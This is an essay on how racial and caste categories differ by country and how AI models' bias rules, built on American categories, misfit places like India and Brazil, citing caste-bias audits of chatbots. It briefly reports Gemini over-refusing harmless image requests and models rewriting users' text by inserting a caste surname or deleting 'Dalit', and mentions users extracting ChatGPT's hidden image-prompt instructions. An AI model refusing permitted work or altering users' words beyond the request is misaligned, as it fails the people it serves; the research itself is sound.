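Even in the United States, people discriminate without checking ancestry. In Spencer's example, the police may treat a Melanesian American as Black because of how he looks, while a college that uses the federal categories would class him as a Pacific Islander. Partly for such reasons, Spencer gave up his claim that "race" has a single American meaning and concluded that it has no global meaning either. Ancestry may matter more in medicine, and Spencer has also defended using the match between the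 federal categories and genetic ancestry groups in medical genetics.

Another country's list might match genetic populations just as well. Bacchini (2024), in *Against a Radical Solution to the Race Problem*, argues that researchers can divide humanity in many ways, with different values of K, and that the other divisions are no less biologically real. Singapore's government, for example, classifies residents as Chinese, Malay, Indian or "Others", and a genetic survey published in 2009 largely distinguished the three named groups. A Singaporean could therefore defend that list much as Spencer defends the American one.

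Spencer's best answer is that the American division appears when researchers sample the whole world fairly. One team added 134 ethnic groups, many of them African, to the usual 52. With the number of clusters (K) set to 5, the program then produced three African clusters and grouped East Asians, Native Americans and Oceanians together. Spencer replies that African groups made up 65 percent of that sample but only 30 percent of the world's ethnic groups. This is a reasonable defence of the five clusters as a summary of the whole species, but someone writing a rule for Singapore doesn't need such a summary.

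The meaning of "race" on American forms is also disputed. Jackson argues in *The Perils of Polysemy* that Spencer conflates three different contexts in which people talk about race. The office that sets the federal standard has denied that the categories have a scientific basis. Bacchini adds that if "race" names the five populations, it should still name them after officials change the list, as they did in 2024. A defender could answer that a name can come to refer to something else. If so, the match with genetics was a temporary feature of American forms, and other countries have even less reason to copy them.

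### How classification changes people

Categories can change the people they describe. Hacking's London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* calls such people "moving targets because our investigations interact with them, and change them." Unlike a rock, a person may adopt a label, resent it, or learn how people with that label are supposed to behave. Experts then find that their description no longer fits, and revise it. Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, called this cycle the looping effect.

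Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality. Around 1970 a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and doctors came to treat having many personalities as a normal symptom. Governments can start such loops too. Lambert, in *Hacking and Human Kinds*, cites the nineteenth-century officials who classified suicides by motive and so helped create the custom of leaving a note.

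"Hispanic" probably went through a loop of this kind. In *Making Hispanics* (2014), the sociologist G. Cristina Mora describes how census officials, activists and Spanish-language television promoted a shared identity among Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans, who had mostly organised separately before. In a 2002 survey cited by Spencer, 56 percent of Hispanic Americans gave "Hispanic" or "Latino" as their race when given that option. The government helped make the category one that these people use for themselves, though they and their common language existed before it.

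A chatbot that repeats one scheme in many countries could lead people there to adopt it. Suppose students in Accra ask it for a survey question on ethnicity and it offers Black, White, Asian and Hispanic, instead of Akan, Ewe, Ga and the other groups that Ghanaians use. A few bad surveys would change little, but if employers and researchers adopted the question, they would publish figures in those terms, and other people would need the terms to discuss them. Root argues that social scientists help to conserve racial divisions just by reporting statistics in racial terms, though he does not measure the effect.

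A chatbot may have less influence than a government because the labels in its answers usually bring no benefits, whereas a diagnosis brings treatment and a census category may bring a university place. Most of the clearest changes in how people identify themselves, such as those at the University of Brasília, came with rewards. But more than a billion people use chatbots, and a user may not notice that an answer contains a category scheme.

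The second half of the loop, in which people change the categories, also differs. Americans who disliked the census categories could lobby the officials responsible, and the officials eventually changed the form. A Ghanaian who ignores a chatbot's categories has no effect on them unless the company learns of it and acts. People might therefore adapt to the scheme without changing it.

### The dispute over Brazil

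In 1999 the French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Loïc Wacquant accused American scholars and foundations of imposing their own racial categories on Brazil. Their essay, *On the Cunning of Imperialist Reason*, argued that American universities export local concerns as if they were universal. It objected that *Orpheus and Power* (1994), a study of Brazil's black movement by the American political scientist Michael Hanchard, applied a sharp division between black and white to a country where colour is a matter of degree and depends partly on class. Bourdieu and Wacquant also thought that foundation money encouraged Brazilian researchers to adopt the American view.

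An older argument about whether Brazil was a "racial democracy" lay behind this. In the 1930s the Brazilian writer Gilberto Freyre began to develop the theory that Portuguese colonisers had mixed unusually freely with other peoples. In their *Introduction* to a book on these ideas, Anderson, Roque and Santos write that his work encouraged people to see Portugal as a relatively tolerant coloniser and Brazil as a possible mixed-race paradise. Many Brazilians were proud of this picture and saw American racial categories as a threat to it.

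Critics of the essay replied that Brazilians had rejected the picture long before American foundations took an interest. Black activists in São Paulo founded the Frente Negra Brasileira (Brazilian Black Front) in 1931, and Brazilian sociologists documented colour prejudice in the 1950s. The historian John French accused Bourdieu and Wacquant of misreading the Brazilian debate. Hanchard answered that the essay treated black Brazilians as passive recipients of foreign ideas, when black movements in different countries had always borrowed from one another. Seigel similarly argues in *Beyond Compare* that research comparing the two countries as separate cases can hide the exchanges between them.

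The best evidence for the imported categories came from Brazilian statistics. In the late 1970s the sociologists Nelson do Valle Silva and Carlos Hasenbalg, who had both studied for doctorates in the United States, compared white Brazilians with black and brown Brazilians as a single group. Silva found that black and brown Brazilians had similar incomes, well below those of white Brazilians, and that differences in education and experience did not explain the whole gap. Many people had believed that brown Brazilians escaped most of the disadvantages that black Brazilians faced.

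This inequality would have been hard to see through Brazilians' everyday colour terms, because speakers used them inconsistently. The military government had also left colour out of the 1970 census, so there were no new national figures for some years. Dividing the population into two groups was crude and ignored how Brazilians usually spoke, but it revealed the inequality. Black activists used the findings in their campaigns, and universities later adopted a similar grouping for their quotas.

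Dividing Brazilians into white and non-white also has drawbacks. In the Amazon it groups many brown people of indigenous descent with the descendants of enslaved Africans. In 2016 the sociologist Ellis Monk found that skin colour, as rated by interviewers, predicted Brazilians' education and occupation better than their census category did. So the two-way division made it easier to show that the inequality existed, but other measures are better for studying who suffers most from it. Bourdieu and Wacquant were right that colour in Brazil is a matter of degree, but this doesn't show that the broader categories were false.

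Germany offers a similar case without the statistics. In the 1980s the African American poet Audre Lorde worked with black women in Berlin who had grown up largely isolated from one another, and they began to call themselves Afro-German. Ludwig describes the term as partly modelled on American experience, although the people it covered had very different histories, from the children of Allied soldiers to migrants from Mozambique. It gave them a way to describe something they had in common. They also chose the term themselves, which is easier to defend than a company choosing one for its users.

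### Why a category's origin does not settle its validity

Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A category that American officials devised for American purposes does not necessarily fail in Brazil. A local origin does not show that a category works either, as the racial categories of apartheid South Africa demonstrated.

A category's history can still count against it if we add a premise linking that history to a present fault, such as that the original purpose still determines the category's boundaries. The old census distinction between quadroons and octoroons, for example, was based on African ancestry and would be a poor way to study discrimination in Peru. The argument would also have to show that Peruvians treat people on some other basis.

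A category's history may also show that nobody checked whether it fitted other countries. If an American team copied its groups from an employment form without considering Ghana, the list gives us no reason to think that those groups matter there. They could still fit by luck, so the right response is to find out by asking Ghanaians or looking at how people in Ghana insult and exclude one another.

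In other cases, a label is objectionable because people remember its history. "Coloured" is an offensive term for a Black person in Britain, but many South Africans use it for themselves, even though apartheid officials used it too. The word's history therefore does much less harm in South Africa than in Britain. We learn this from how people react to the word now, since its origin alone would not show it.

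Bourdieu and Wacquant's most persuasive point is that a category's popularity among researchers is poor evidence that it fits if money and prestige spread it. They needed a further argument to show that the category misdescribed Brazil, and the evidence was against them on the central question of whether Brazil had a large racial inequality.

### Two kinds of relativism

Even if races vary from place to place, it doesn't follow that the wrong of racial discrimination varies too. Relativism about categories holds that the groups people belong to depend on where they are. This doesn't imply relativism about the wrong, which holds that whether it is acceptable to demean or exclude people for belonging to a group depends on what the local society approves of.

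The meaning of a group category can depend on local convention without the wrongness of discrimination depending on local opinion. Who owns a field depends on local property law, but it doesn't follow that stealing is acceptable wherever people approve of it. Likewise, someone can hold that in every society it is wrong to treat people as worth less because of the inherited group others there assign them to. This principle protects Dalits in India and Tutsi in Rwanda. It also protects a man who is classed as white in Salvador and black in Atlanta, though he may need its protection mainly in Atlanta.

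Root allows for this by separating whether a category is real from whether people ought to use it. Race can be real in a town because everyone there enforces it, and they can all be wrong to do so. One could also be a relativist only about the second question, believing that races are the same biological populations everywhere but that each society may decide how to treat them.

India's government combines a local category with a firm moral rule: it treats caste as distinct from race, and the country's constitution forbids caste discrimination. At the 2001 United Nations conference against racism in Durban, the government opposed treating caste as a form of race, while many Dalit activists wanted the conference to take up caste discrimination. A year later, the UN committee that monitors the convention against racial discrimination said that the word "descent" in the convention covers caste,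 which India disputes. The government and its critics disagree about how to classify caste and who should supervise India, but neither side says that caste discrimination is acceptable.

Separating the two claims does not prove that discrimination is wrong everywhere. Someone who thinks all morality is local will reject the general principle too, and facts about categories can't settle that argument. But the appeal to local approval is often weaker than it looks, because people within a society disagree. Someone who excuses a caste insult because "Indians accept caste" is taking one side in a dispute among Indians. B. R. Ambedkar, a Dalit who later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, called for the abolition of caste in 1936.

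Applying the principle also requires local knowledge. Many activists in Brazil choose to call themselves *negro*, while the English counterpart now sounds insulting to most Americans. Whether a remark demeans someone depends on such facts, so the same moral rule can require different answers in São Paulo and Chicago.

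## What happens when a model's categories do not fit the country

A category scheme can fail in a country in at least four ways. It may lack an attribute that matters there, put people in the wrong group, hide differences within a broad group, or include groups that make no sense there. A model can also treat people badly when nothing is wrong with its rules, so bias alone does not show that the category list is at fault.

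### When the list omits caste

Suppose a company's list of protected attributes leaves out caste. The staff who write training examples and tests work from that list, so none of their examples concern caste, and the model's test scores don't fall when it prefers Brahmins, the traditional priestly caste, to Dalits. The model keeps whatever caste associations it learned from its training text, and the company first hears of the problem from a journalist or an angry user.

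Indian researchers made this criticism before ChatGPT existed. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues drew on 36 interviews to argue that fairness methods built on Western assumptions would not carry over to India. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), Shaily Bhatt and colleagues set out the attributes, including caste and region, that tests of language technology in India should cover.

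Researchers later measured caste bias in chatbots. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 short stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. In half of the prompts, they asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. They used government records to sort each caste into one of four official groups: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes (a large middle category that also receives reserved places) and General castes (all others). In some runs, the model started afresh for each story. In others, the prompt included its earlier stories and a request for "another" or "a different" one. The table shows the results for birth stories, in percent.

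| State | General castes: population | Plain request | "Another" | "A different" | Scheduled Castes: population | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27 | 70 | 16 | 27 | 18 | 8 |
| Odisha | 15 | 50 | 11 | 27 | 17 | 5 |
| Tamil Nadu | 5 | 52 | 12 | 27 | 24 | 2 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76 | 73 | 65 | 20 | 4 |

Each figure for the stories is based on about 100 stories, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps under the plain request are far too large to be chance. Requests for variety had inconsistent effects. In Rajasthan, asking for "a different" story brought the General castes down to exactly their share of the population, but in Uttar Pradesh it hardly helped.

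The population shares of the General castes and Other Backward Classes are only estimates, but the underrepresentation of Scheduled Castes doesn't depend on them. People may also disagree about whether fiction should match the population. Still, someone who asks for ten stories about births in Uttar Pradesh and gets seven or eight about privileged families is given an odd picture of the state.

In *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, Zaveri and Shah (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to shortlist three job candidates from twelve engineering résumés. Four résumés had surnames typical of Scheduled Castes, four of Scheduled Tribes and four of everyone else. They repeated the test 1,000 times with the names and résumés reshuffled. The models chose candidates from the two marginalised groups only 16 percent of the time, although these candidates made up two thirds of the field.

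Other researchers looked directly for caste stereotypes. In *DECASTE*, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2025) tested several models on social, economic, educational and political themes. They found notably higher bias scores when they compared dominant castes with Dalits or with Shudras, the lowest of the four traditional ranks. In the earlier *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh examined how the image generator Stable Diffusion depicts people of various castes and the work they do.

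The best-known test is an October 2025 investigation for MIT Technology Review, Christopher's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*. It used sentences from *Indian-BhED* (2023), a set of Indian stereotypes, and had GPT-5 fill a blank with one of two groups, such as Dalit or Brahmin. GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer for 80 of 105 sentences. Some sentences are fairer tests than others. Most people who clean sewers in India are Dalits, so "Dalit" is a good guess as well as a stereotype when the sentence is about a sewage cleaner. No similar fact justifies answering "Brahmin" when the sentence is about someone clever.

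In July 2026 the researcher David Sathuluri ran similar prompts on Grok, Gemini and Claude for *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, an audit for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. All three models gave dominant-caste surnames such as Sharma to "the most intelligent engineer". When asked who was doing manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent practice of removing human waste by hand, Grok proposed Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is associated with the communities long forced to do it. Gemini and Claude gave less specific names, and none of the three objected to the question. The audit does not state the number of prompts or the model versions, so it is better evidence that such answers occur than of how often they occur.

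Larger tests from 2026 suggest that the problem persists but varies widely between models. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) indicates a person's group through associated characteristics instead of naming it. Caste produced the most bias, with an average score of 0.60 for openly available models. Two small commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.23) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.15), scored much lower. *Sima AIunty* (2026) extends the tests to matchmaking, where families often rank one another by caste. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these tests.

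### When people end up in the wrong group

Christopher's article opens with a sociologist, Dhiraj Singha, who asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application. The application did not include his surname, but ChatGPT added "Sharma", apparently based on an "s" in his email address. Singha is a Dalit surname where he comes from, while Sharma suggests a privileged caste.

The error happens when information is missing and the model fills the gap with whatever is most common in its training text, a guess that carries a group label. Singha could correct the letter because he read it before sending it. If an employer's software had made the same guess while sorting applications, he would probably never have found out.

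The same thing can happen when a scheme offers too few groups, or when a program reduces a probability to a single label. Zaveri and Shah also asked the models to invent names for Indians in 128 kinds of job, then inferred caste with a program that uses the surnames of about 140 million people. The program estimates what share of the people with each surname belong to each group, and the researchers assigned the surname to the largest group. If 40 percent of the people with a surname belong to Scheduled Castes and 60 percent do not, this method counts none of them as Scheduled Caste.

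No more than 4 percent of the models' names were classified as Scheduled Caste in any division of the job market, compared with 17.9 percent of India's workers. But the same method would probably find too few Scheduled Castes in a random sample of real Indians, so the true gap is likely to be smaller. Adding up the probabilities would have avoided this problem. Each use of a surname with a 40 percent probability of being Scheduled Caste, for example, would have counted as 0.4 of a Scheduled Caste person.

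A model can also delete a group label that someone chose to include. In the July 2026 audit, Gemini deleted "Dalit" from "a Dalit researcher" while making an email more professional. Claude deleted the word from one person's biography and kept it in another's, while Grok was more likely to leave it in. Many Dalits use the word with pride, and these writers had included it themselves. A model may delete the word because it has learned that caste is a delicate subject. If so, adding caste to a list of sensitive attributes could make these deletions more common.

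### When a broad group hides a gap

Imagine an assistant with 1,000 users whom its developer classes as Asian. It serves 900 of them correctly 95 percent of the time. The other 100 speak a language that it handles badly, and it serves them correctly only 60 percent of the time. The average for the whole group is

(900 × 95% + 100 × 60%) ÷ 1,000 = 91.5%

If White users also average 91.5 percent, the developer's report will show no difference between the two groups. It will miss the 35-point gap because it has no row for the 100 people with the worse results.

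The smaller the badly served minority, the harder it is to detect from the group's average. If the minority is a share p of the group, the average is 95 − 35p. A minority of 10 percent lowers the average by 3.5 points, which an attentive developer might notice, but a minority of 2 percent lowers it by only 0.7 points, which would look like noise. Testing more users makes the average more precise but does not reveal the gap if everyone has the same label.

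In research on caste, Zaveri and Shah similarly put Brahmins and Other Backward Classes together in a residual category called "others", which they treat as dominant relative to the two marginalised groups. They acknowledge that this category is very mixed. Other Backward Classes accounted for 19 percent of births in the stories that Seth and colleagues collected from Uttar Pradesh under the plain request, but they make up about 50 percent of the population. A study with only three groups would have counted them among the favoured.

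Averages across attributes can mislead in the same way. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven recent models read transcripts of emergency calls and rate, on a five-point scale, how urgently the police should respond. Two versions of each call differed only in one detail, such as whether the suspect was "a Black man". The researchers ran the test in English and Mandarin and measured how much the detail changed the rating, ignoring whether it went up or down.

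| Average shift, in points on the scale | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

Gender mattered roughly twice as much in Mandarin, and race twice as much in English, although the bottom row makes the models look about equally biased in the two languages. The shifts were concentrated in ambiguous calls. A suspect's religion could change the answer when someone reported a man loitering near a monument, but the models rated a stabbing in progress the same whoever the suspect was. A model would therefore look fairer on average if the test included a larger share of unambiguous calls.

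Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, found a similar crossover with 12,000 Reddit posts in four languages and six older models. Overall scores for Spanish and German were almost identical, at 0.315 and 0.319, but Spanish was higher for gender and German for race and religion. The score needs careful reading. Each model chose ten times between a stereotyped and an unstereotyped version of a sentence, and the score measures how lopsided the choices were:

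score = 2 × |stereotyped choices − 5| ÷ 10

A model that always picks the stereotype scores 1, and so does a model that always avoids it. A model that chose by coin toss would average about 0.25, because ten tosses seldom split evenly. The commercial models mostly scored below that. Sun's results are therefore useful as a warning about averages but provide very little evidence about which language gets the more prejudiced answers.

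*Lost in Translation* (2026), another multilingual test, is even more cautious and warns that its results do not support calling any model fair or unfair in a given language. It includes 21 newly written items on caste, tribal affiliation and labour migration, which a native speaker had checked only in Hindi.

### When a rule brings in groups that make no sense

Image generators supplied the most public example of a rule applied in the wrong setting. Early versions tended to draw white men when a user asked for a chief executive. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender, DALL-E 2 would now show people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. The aim was sensible, and OpenAI reported that users saw much more varied results.

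In the autumn of 2023, ChatGPT rewrote each image request before passing it to DALL-E 3. OpenAI confirmed that it did this partly to reduce bias, but the wording of the instructions is known only from users who persuaded ChatGPT to repeat them, and their copies may be incomplete or slightly wrong. In the most widely circulated version, ChatGPT was to specify each person's descent and give each possibility equal probability. The examples of descent were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White.

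If that text is accurate, white people were on the list twice and East Asians were missing. The groups would suit a crowd in Los Angeles moderately well. Applying them to a picture of office workers in Seoul would replace nearly everyone with people from other groups. In a picture of a village in Bihar, all the inhabitants would fall under South Asian, so the list would not distinguish between them. The text also included an instruction to keep choices grounded in reality, so a good model could have avoided the worst results, but it would have had to decide for itself when reality should override the list.

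In February 2024 users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers of 1943 and received, among others, a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also said the model had become far too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

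Raghavan's explanation makes it fairly clear that when a request does not mention ethnicity, the system treats it as unspecified and varies it, even if the setting the user names already determines who should appear. The picture then contradicts the setting. Google did not publish the instruction, if there was a single one. Users extracted a text that told the system to add different genders and ethnicities when the user had not done so, but the company's word "tuning" could equally refer to training rather than an instruction.

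The pictures that caused the outcry were wrong about history, but a rule of this kind can also produce pictures that are wrong about a place, for the same reason. Raghavan said Google wanted its pictures to show a range of people partly because its users come from all over the world. Users in Lagos may well want more pictures of people like themselves, but showing a mixture of American groups in every picture of a classroom would not give them that.

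Researchers sometimes make a milder version of this mistake. For their Mandarin transcripts, Guey and colleagues had an interpreter substitute Chinese streets and institutions but kept the Black suspect. Race had less effect in Mandarin, which could mean that the models are less prejudiced in that language or that the test used the wrong group, since a Chinese caller is more likely to mention that a suspect looks Uighur or comes from Henan. Sun likewise compared White with Black in all four languages. In posts from Mexico, comparing White and Indigenous people would probably have revealed more.

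### Whether the rules are to blame

None of the caste studies shows that leaving caste out of a specification's list of groups caused the bias. The simplest alternative explanation is that models learn caste stereotypes from their training text and would have learned them whatever the rules said. English text about India comes disproportionately from educated, higher-caste writers. A model that favours the most likely continuation can then exaggerate the imbalance. If 60 percent of the weddings in its training text are high-caste, nearly all the weddings it writes may be high-caste, because that is the most likely option each time.

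Seth and colleagues think this is what happened, and their results on religion support them. Muslims make up about 19 percent of the population of Uttar Pradesh, but only 0 to 5 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's birth stories set there were about Muslims, depending on the prompt. There is plenty of text by and about Indian Muslims, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the gap. Religion is also on almost every company's list of protected attributes, yet outside Odisha, asking for variety reduced the religious skew less than the caste skew. Listing an attribute evidently does not guarantee that its groups will appear, since a rule against demeaning Muslims doesn't require a model to write about them.

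The category lists may themselves be part of the problem. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested nine types of bias and found the strongest stereotyping on the attributes that researchers have studied least, including caste. The researchers infer that companies reduce bias where benchmarks measure it, rather than where it does most harm. This is plausible, though they work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety testing. *IndiCASA* (G S, S and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available models on 2,575 sentences about India. It similarly found less bias about religion than about other attributes, and attributed this to "global debiasing efforts".

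However, the same study also found notably persistent bias about disability, even though disability is on the main American lists and in the standard benchmarks. Caste may also score badly for a simpler reason. It is a ranking, and much of what people write about it describes who is above whom, so a model might learn stronger stereotypes about caste than about religion even if developers had worked equally hard on both.

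A study from the Netherlands gives weak evidence that developers' corrections for bias follow American groups. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to approve or reject requests for loans, jobs and visas from people of six backgrounds. Both models tended to favour African-American applicants, which the researchers think may be an over-correction from training. GPT-3.5 was usually less favourable to Turkish applicants, who belong to one of the largest minorities in the Netherlands, than to European-Americans. The pattern was less clear for GPT-4o. When the requests were in Dutch and stated the applicant's background, it also favoured Moroccans and was least favourable to European-Americans. The results fit the idea that training protected one American minority more than a Dutch one, but they don't establish it.

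Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's usage policy names caste and OpenAI's rule on hateful content does not, but Claude and ChatGPT also differ in their training text, methods and graders. A company's models can also behave differently from one another under the same list. According to Christopher, the older GPT-4o refused many of the harshest caste prompts that GPT-5 completed.

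### Evidence from system prompts

Prompts are easier to study than training because researchers can change the text and leave the model alone. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, did this with six commercial models and 50 descriptions of people, such as "a Christian" or "a union leader". They told the model who the user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message, and asked it to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups. For each group they measured how much the negativity of the text varied with the audience:

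bias = highest negative sentiment for any audience − lowest for any audience

Averaged over all groups, this spread was larger with the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference was greatest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.335) and almost zero for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo", but it described centrists neutrally when the user's own message gave the same information.

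Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to position, but the wording differed as well. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the description. A model that follows the longer instruction will slant its answers towards a socialist or a Christian wherever the instruction appears. The instruction could also explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro, told in the system prompt that it was talking to a Black user, ranked transplant patients in an imitation of Black American speech. The experiment shows that a sentence about a group in a system prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably, but not how much of the change comes from position.

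The study's researchers, most of them based in Germany, took their attributes from the European Union's data protection law, which is why they included trade union membership. Under race and ethnicity they listed White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Indigenous, Middle Eastern and Mixed Race. Apart from Mixed Race, the list is close to the American federal standard of 2024. The list has no entry for Turks or Roma, who face a good deal of prejudice in Germany, and the study's attributes do not include caste.

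Huijzer and Chen tested something closer to a behaviour specification. One of their instructions told the model that its answer must be identical regardless of "age, name, gender, race, ethnicity". The most effective version combined this rule with a description of the model as an unbiased expert and a series of steps to follow. It reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27 percent on average. A list in a prompt may help, although the role and the steps could have caused much of the reduction. The researchers never changed which attributes were on the list, so they can't say whether naming an attribute reduces bias related to it.

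### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run the direct test, which would give one model two lists that differ only in the word "caste" and compare its behaviour. Zaveri and Shah came closest when they asked for names of Indian workers and added that the answer should include General, OBC, SC and ST castes. The share of marginalised castes rose, but the models placed them disproportionately in jobs that need little education. However, this prompt asked the models to include particular groups, and a rule against discrimination might work quite differently.

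Anyone with access to a commercial model could run the version with prompts cheaply in a day. One system prompt would forbid demeaning or disadvantaging people by race or religion, and a second would add caste. A third would instead add something irrelevant, such as eye colour, because a longer list might make a model more careful about everything. The effect of naming caste would be the fall in caste bias under the second prompt minus any fall under the third. If a model gives stereotyped answers to 20 percent of caste questions, researchers would need roughly 900 questions per prompt for a good chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent.

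Training is harder to test, and probably more important. Researchers would train copies of a model on two specifications that differ in that one word, much as Li and colleagues did with their two explanations of the same cheese preferences. The training examples and the graders' instructions would have to reflect the difference. Each version would need several copies, because two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models. A university could do this with a small open model, but only a company could do it with a model like the ones people in India use.

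What the researchers measure matters as much as how they design the test. Naming caste is most likely to affect jokes about Dalits, which clearly fall under a rule against demeaning people. Shortlists come under a rule on fairness, and the castes of characters in stories arguably come under neither. If naming caste changed the jokes but not the stories, leaving caste out would explain some of the bias that researchers have reported, and the training text would be the more likely cause of the rest. The researchers should also check whether the longer list makes a model delete "Dalit" from biographies or refuse ordinary questions about caste quotas.

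They should include some groups that neither list names, such as the Burakumin in Japan or migrants from Henan in China. A model that learns to protect caste might extend the same protection to these groups because their situation is similar. Or it might treat the longer list as complete and protect them less than before.

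## How to choose categories for a system used in many countries

The right categories depend on what they are used for. A rule against insults, a rule on equal treatment and a table reporting how well a system serves different groups have different requirements, so a company that uses one list for all three will probably get at least one wrong.

A rule against insults can use overlapping categories because it doesn't have to assign each person to exactly one. It also has to cover insults based on a wrong guess, since a caste taunt can hurt someone who doesn't belong to that caste. *General Comment No. 20* (2009), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, relies by default on how people identify themselves. It also protects people whom others perceive as members of a group and people associated with a group, such as the parent of a child with a disability.

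A rule on equal treatment needs a list of characteristics that should not affect a decision, with exceptions for cases where they should. Political opinion belongs on that list, because a model that screens tenants should not reject people for how they vote. But including political opinion in a rule against insults could forbid most political satire.

A reporting table needs groups as well as attributes. Each person must go in one row, or in several under a stated rule. Each row must contain enough people to give reliable figures, and the rows must stay the same long enough to compare one year with the next.

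Rule writers can use one of six broad designs or combine several: one closed list for all countries, an open list with a test, separate national lists, self-description, measures such as skin tone in place of race, and no group categories.

### One closed list for every country

A closed list works best for a short, absolute prohibition. Users can see what it covers, graders have little to disagree about, and developers can write test questions for every entry. An obvious way to build one is to combine lists that lawyers have already drafted.

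| | Attributes named | Wording | Where caste fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, 1948 | race, colour, language, sex, religion, opinion (political or other), national origin, social origin, birth, property | open ("other status") | social origin, birth or other status |
| India, article 15 | religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth | closed | caste |
| South Africa, section 9 | race, gender, sex, pregnancy, marital status, ethnic or social origin, colour, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion, conscience, belief, culture, language, birth | open ("including") | social origin or birth |
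| Japan, article 14 | race, creed, sex, social status, family origin | closed | social status or family origin |
| Canada, section 15 | race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age, mental or physical disability | open ("in particular") | perhaps ethnic origin, otherwise an addition |

The constitutional lists reflect what their drafters had reason to worry about. India's includes caste. Japan's includes family origin, and the same constitution abolished the peerage. A combined list would have more than twenty entries and would still have gaps. South Africa's constitution lists sixteen entries, and HIV status is not among them. But because the word "including" introduces the list, the Constitutional Court could still rule in 2000 for a man whom the national airline had refused to hire as a cabin attendant because he had HIV.

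People who apply a list of categories tend to expand it, even when it looks closed. Japan's Supreme Court has treated the categories in article 14 of the constitution as examples since 1964, and in 2014 India's Supreme Court read "sex" as covering gender identity. Judges publish their reasons, so others can learn what the list now means, but a grader who decides without explanation that "religion" includes caste leaves no such record. A closed list for an AI model may therefore be less predictable than it looks.

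### An open list with a test

An open list can protect a group that its authors forgot or had never heard of. Its main weakness is that readers may disagree about what it covers, and some will benefit from reading it narrowly.

This has happened with caste in international law. The International Dalit Solidarity Network's *Caste and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* describes an October 1948 drafting debate in which an Indian delegate proposed listing "caste" instead of "birth". Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, replied that people were trying to outgrow such words and that "property or other status" took account of the suggestion. The Chinese delegate thought "social origin" included caste. India accepted that the general terms were broad enough and did not insist.

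A vague word, "descent", also caused the later dispute over whether the convention against racial discrimination covers caste. Adding the word "caste" would have prevented it. In 1996 India said that "descent" clearly referred to race. A member of the monitoring committee answered that the drafters would then not have needed both words. Japan has also rejected the committee's reading, under which the convention would cover the Burakumin, while Nepal has reported on caste without objecting.

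A general term is easier to apply if it comes with signs to look for. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General Recommendation XXIX on Article 1, Paragraph 1, of the Convention (Descent)* (2002) lists several signs that a group suffers because of inherited status. For instance, members may be unable to change their status, face penalties for marrying outside the group, have to use separate wells or places of worship, or be called polluting. A reader could use these signs to recognise hereditary castes in Senegal or Mali as well as Dalits in India.

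Canadian courts have a more general test, which they use to decide whether a law violates the constitution's guarantee of equality. They describe it as two steps, but the account in the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 15* shows that a case can involve four questions:

1. Does the law treat people differently, in its wording or in its effects, because of a personal characteristic?
2. Is that characteristic on the list or "analogous" to those on it? An analogous characteristic is one that people cannot change, or could change only at an unacceptable cost to their identity. Like the listed ones, it is also a basis for stereotyped decisions or marks a group that has historically suffered discrimination.
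3. Can the government show that the measure is meant to improve the conditions of a disadvantaged group? If so, the claim fails.
4. If not, does the law impose a burden or deny a benefit in a way that reinforces, perpetuates or worsens disadvantage? This is the current wording, as given by Mason (2024), in *Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms*.

The claimant doesn't have to prove that the government intended to discriminate. This makes the test easier to apply to AI, because it is often unclear what it would mean for a model to intend something.

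The Supreme Court of Canada has accepted non-citizenship, marital status, sexual orientation and two kinds of residence status specific to Indigenous communities as analogous grounds. It has rejected province of residence, occupation and a taste for marijuana. A characteristic remains protected in later cases once the court has accepted it. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Analogous Grounds* (2019), judges also consider whether other human rights laws already protect the characteristic.

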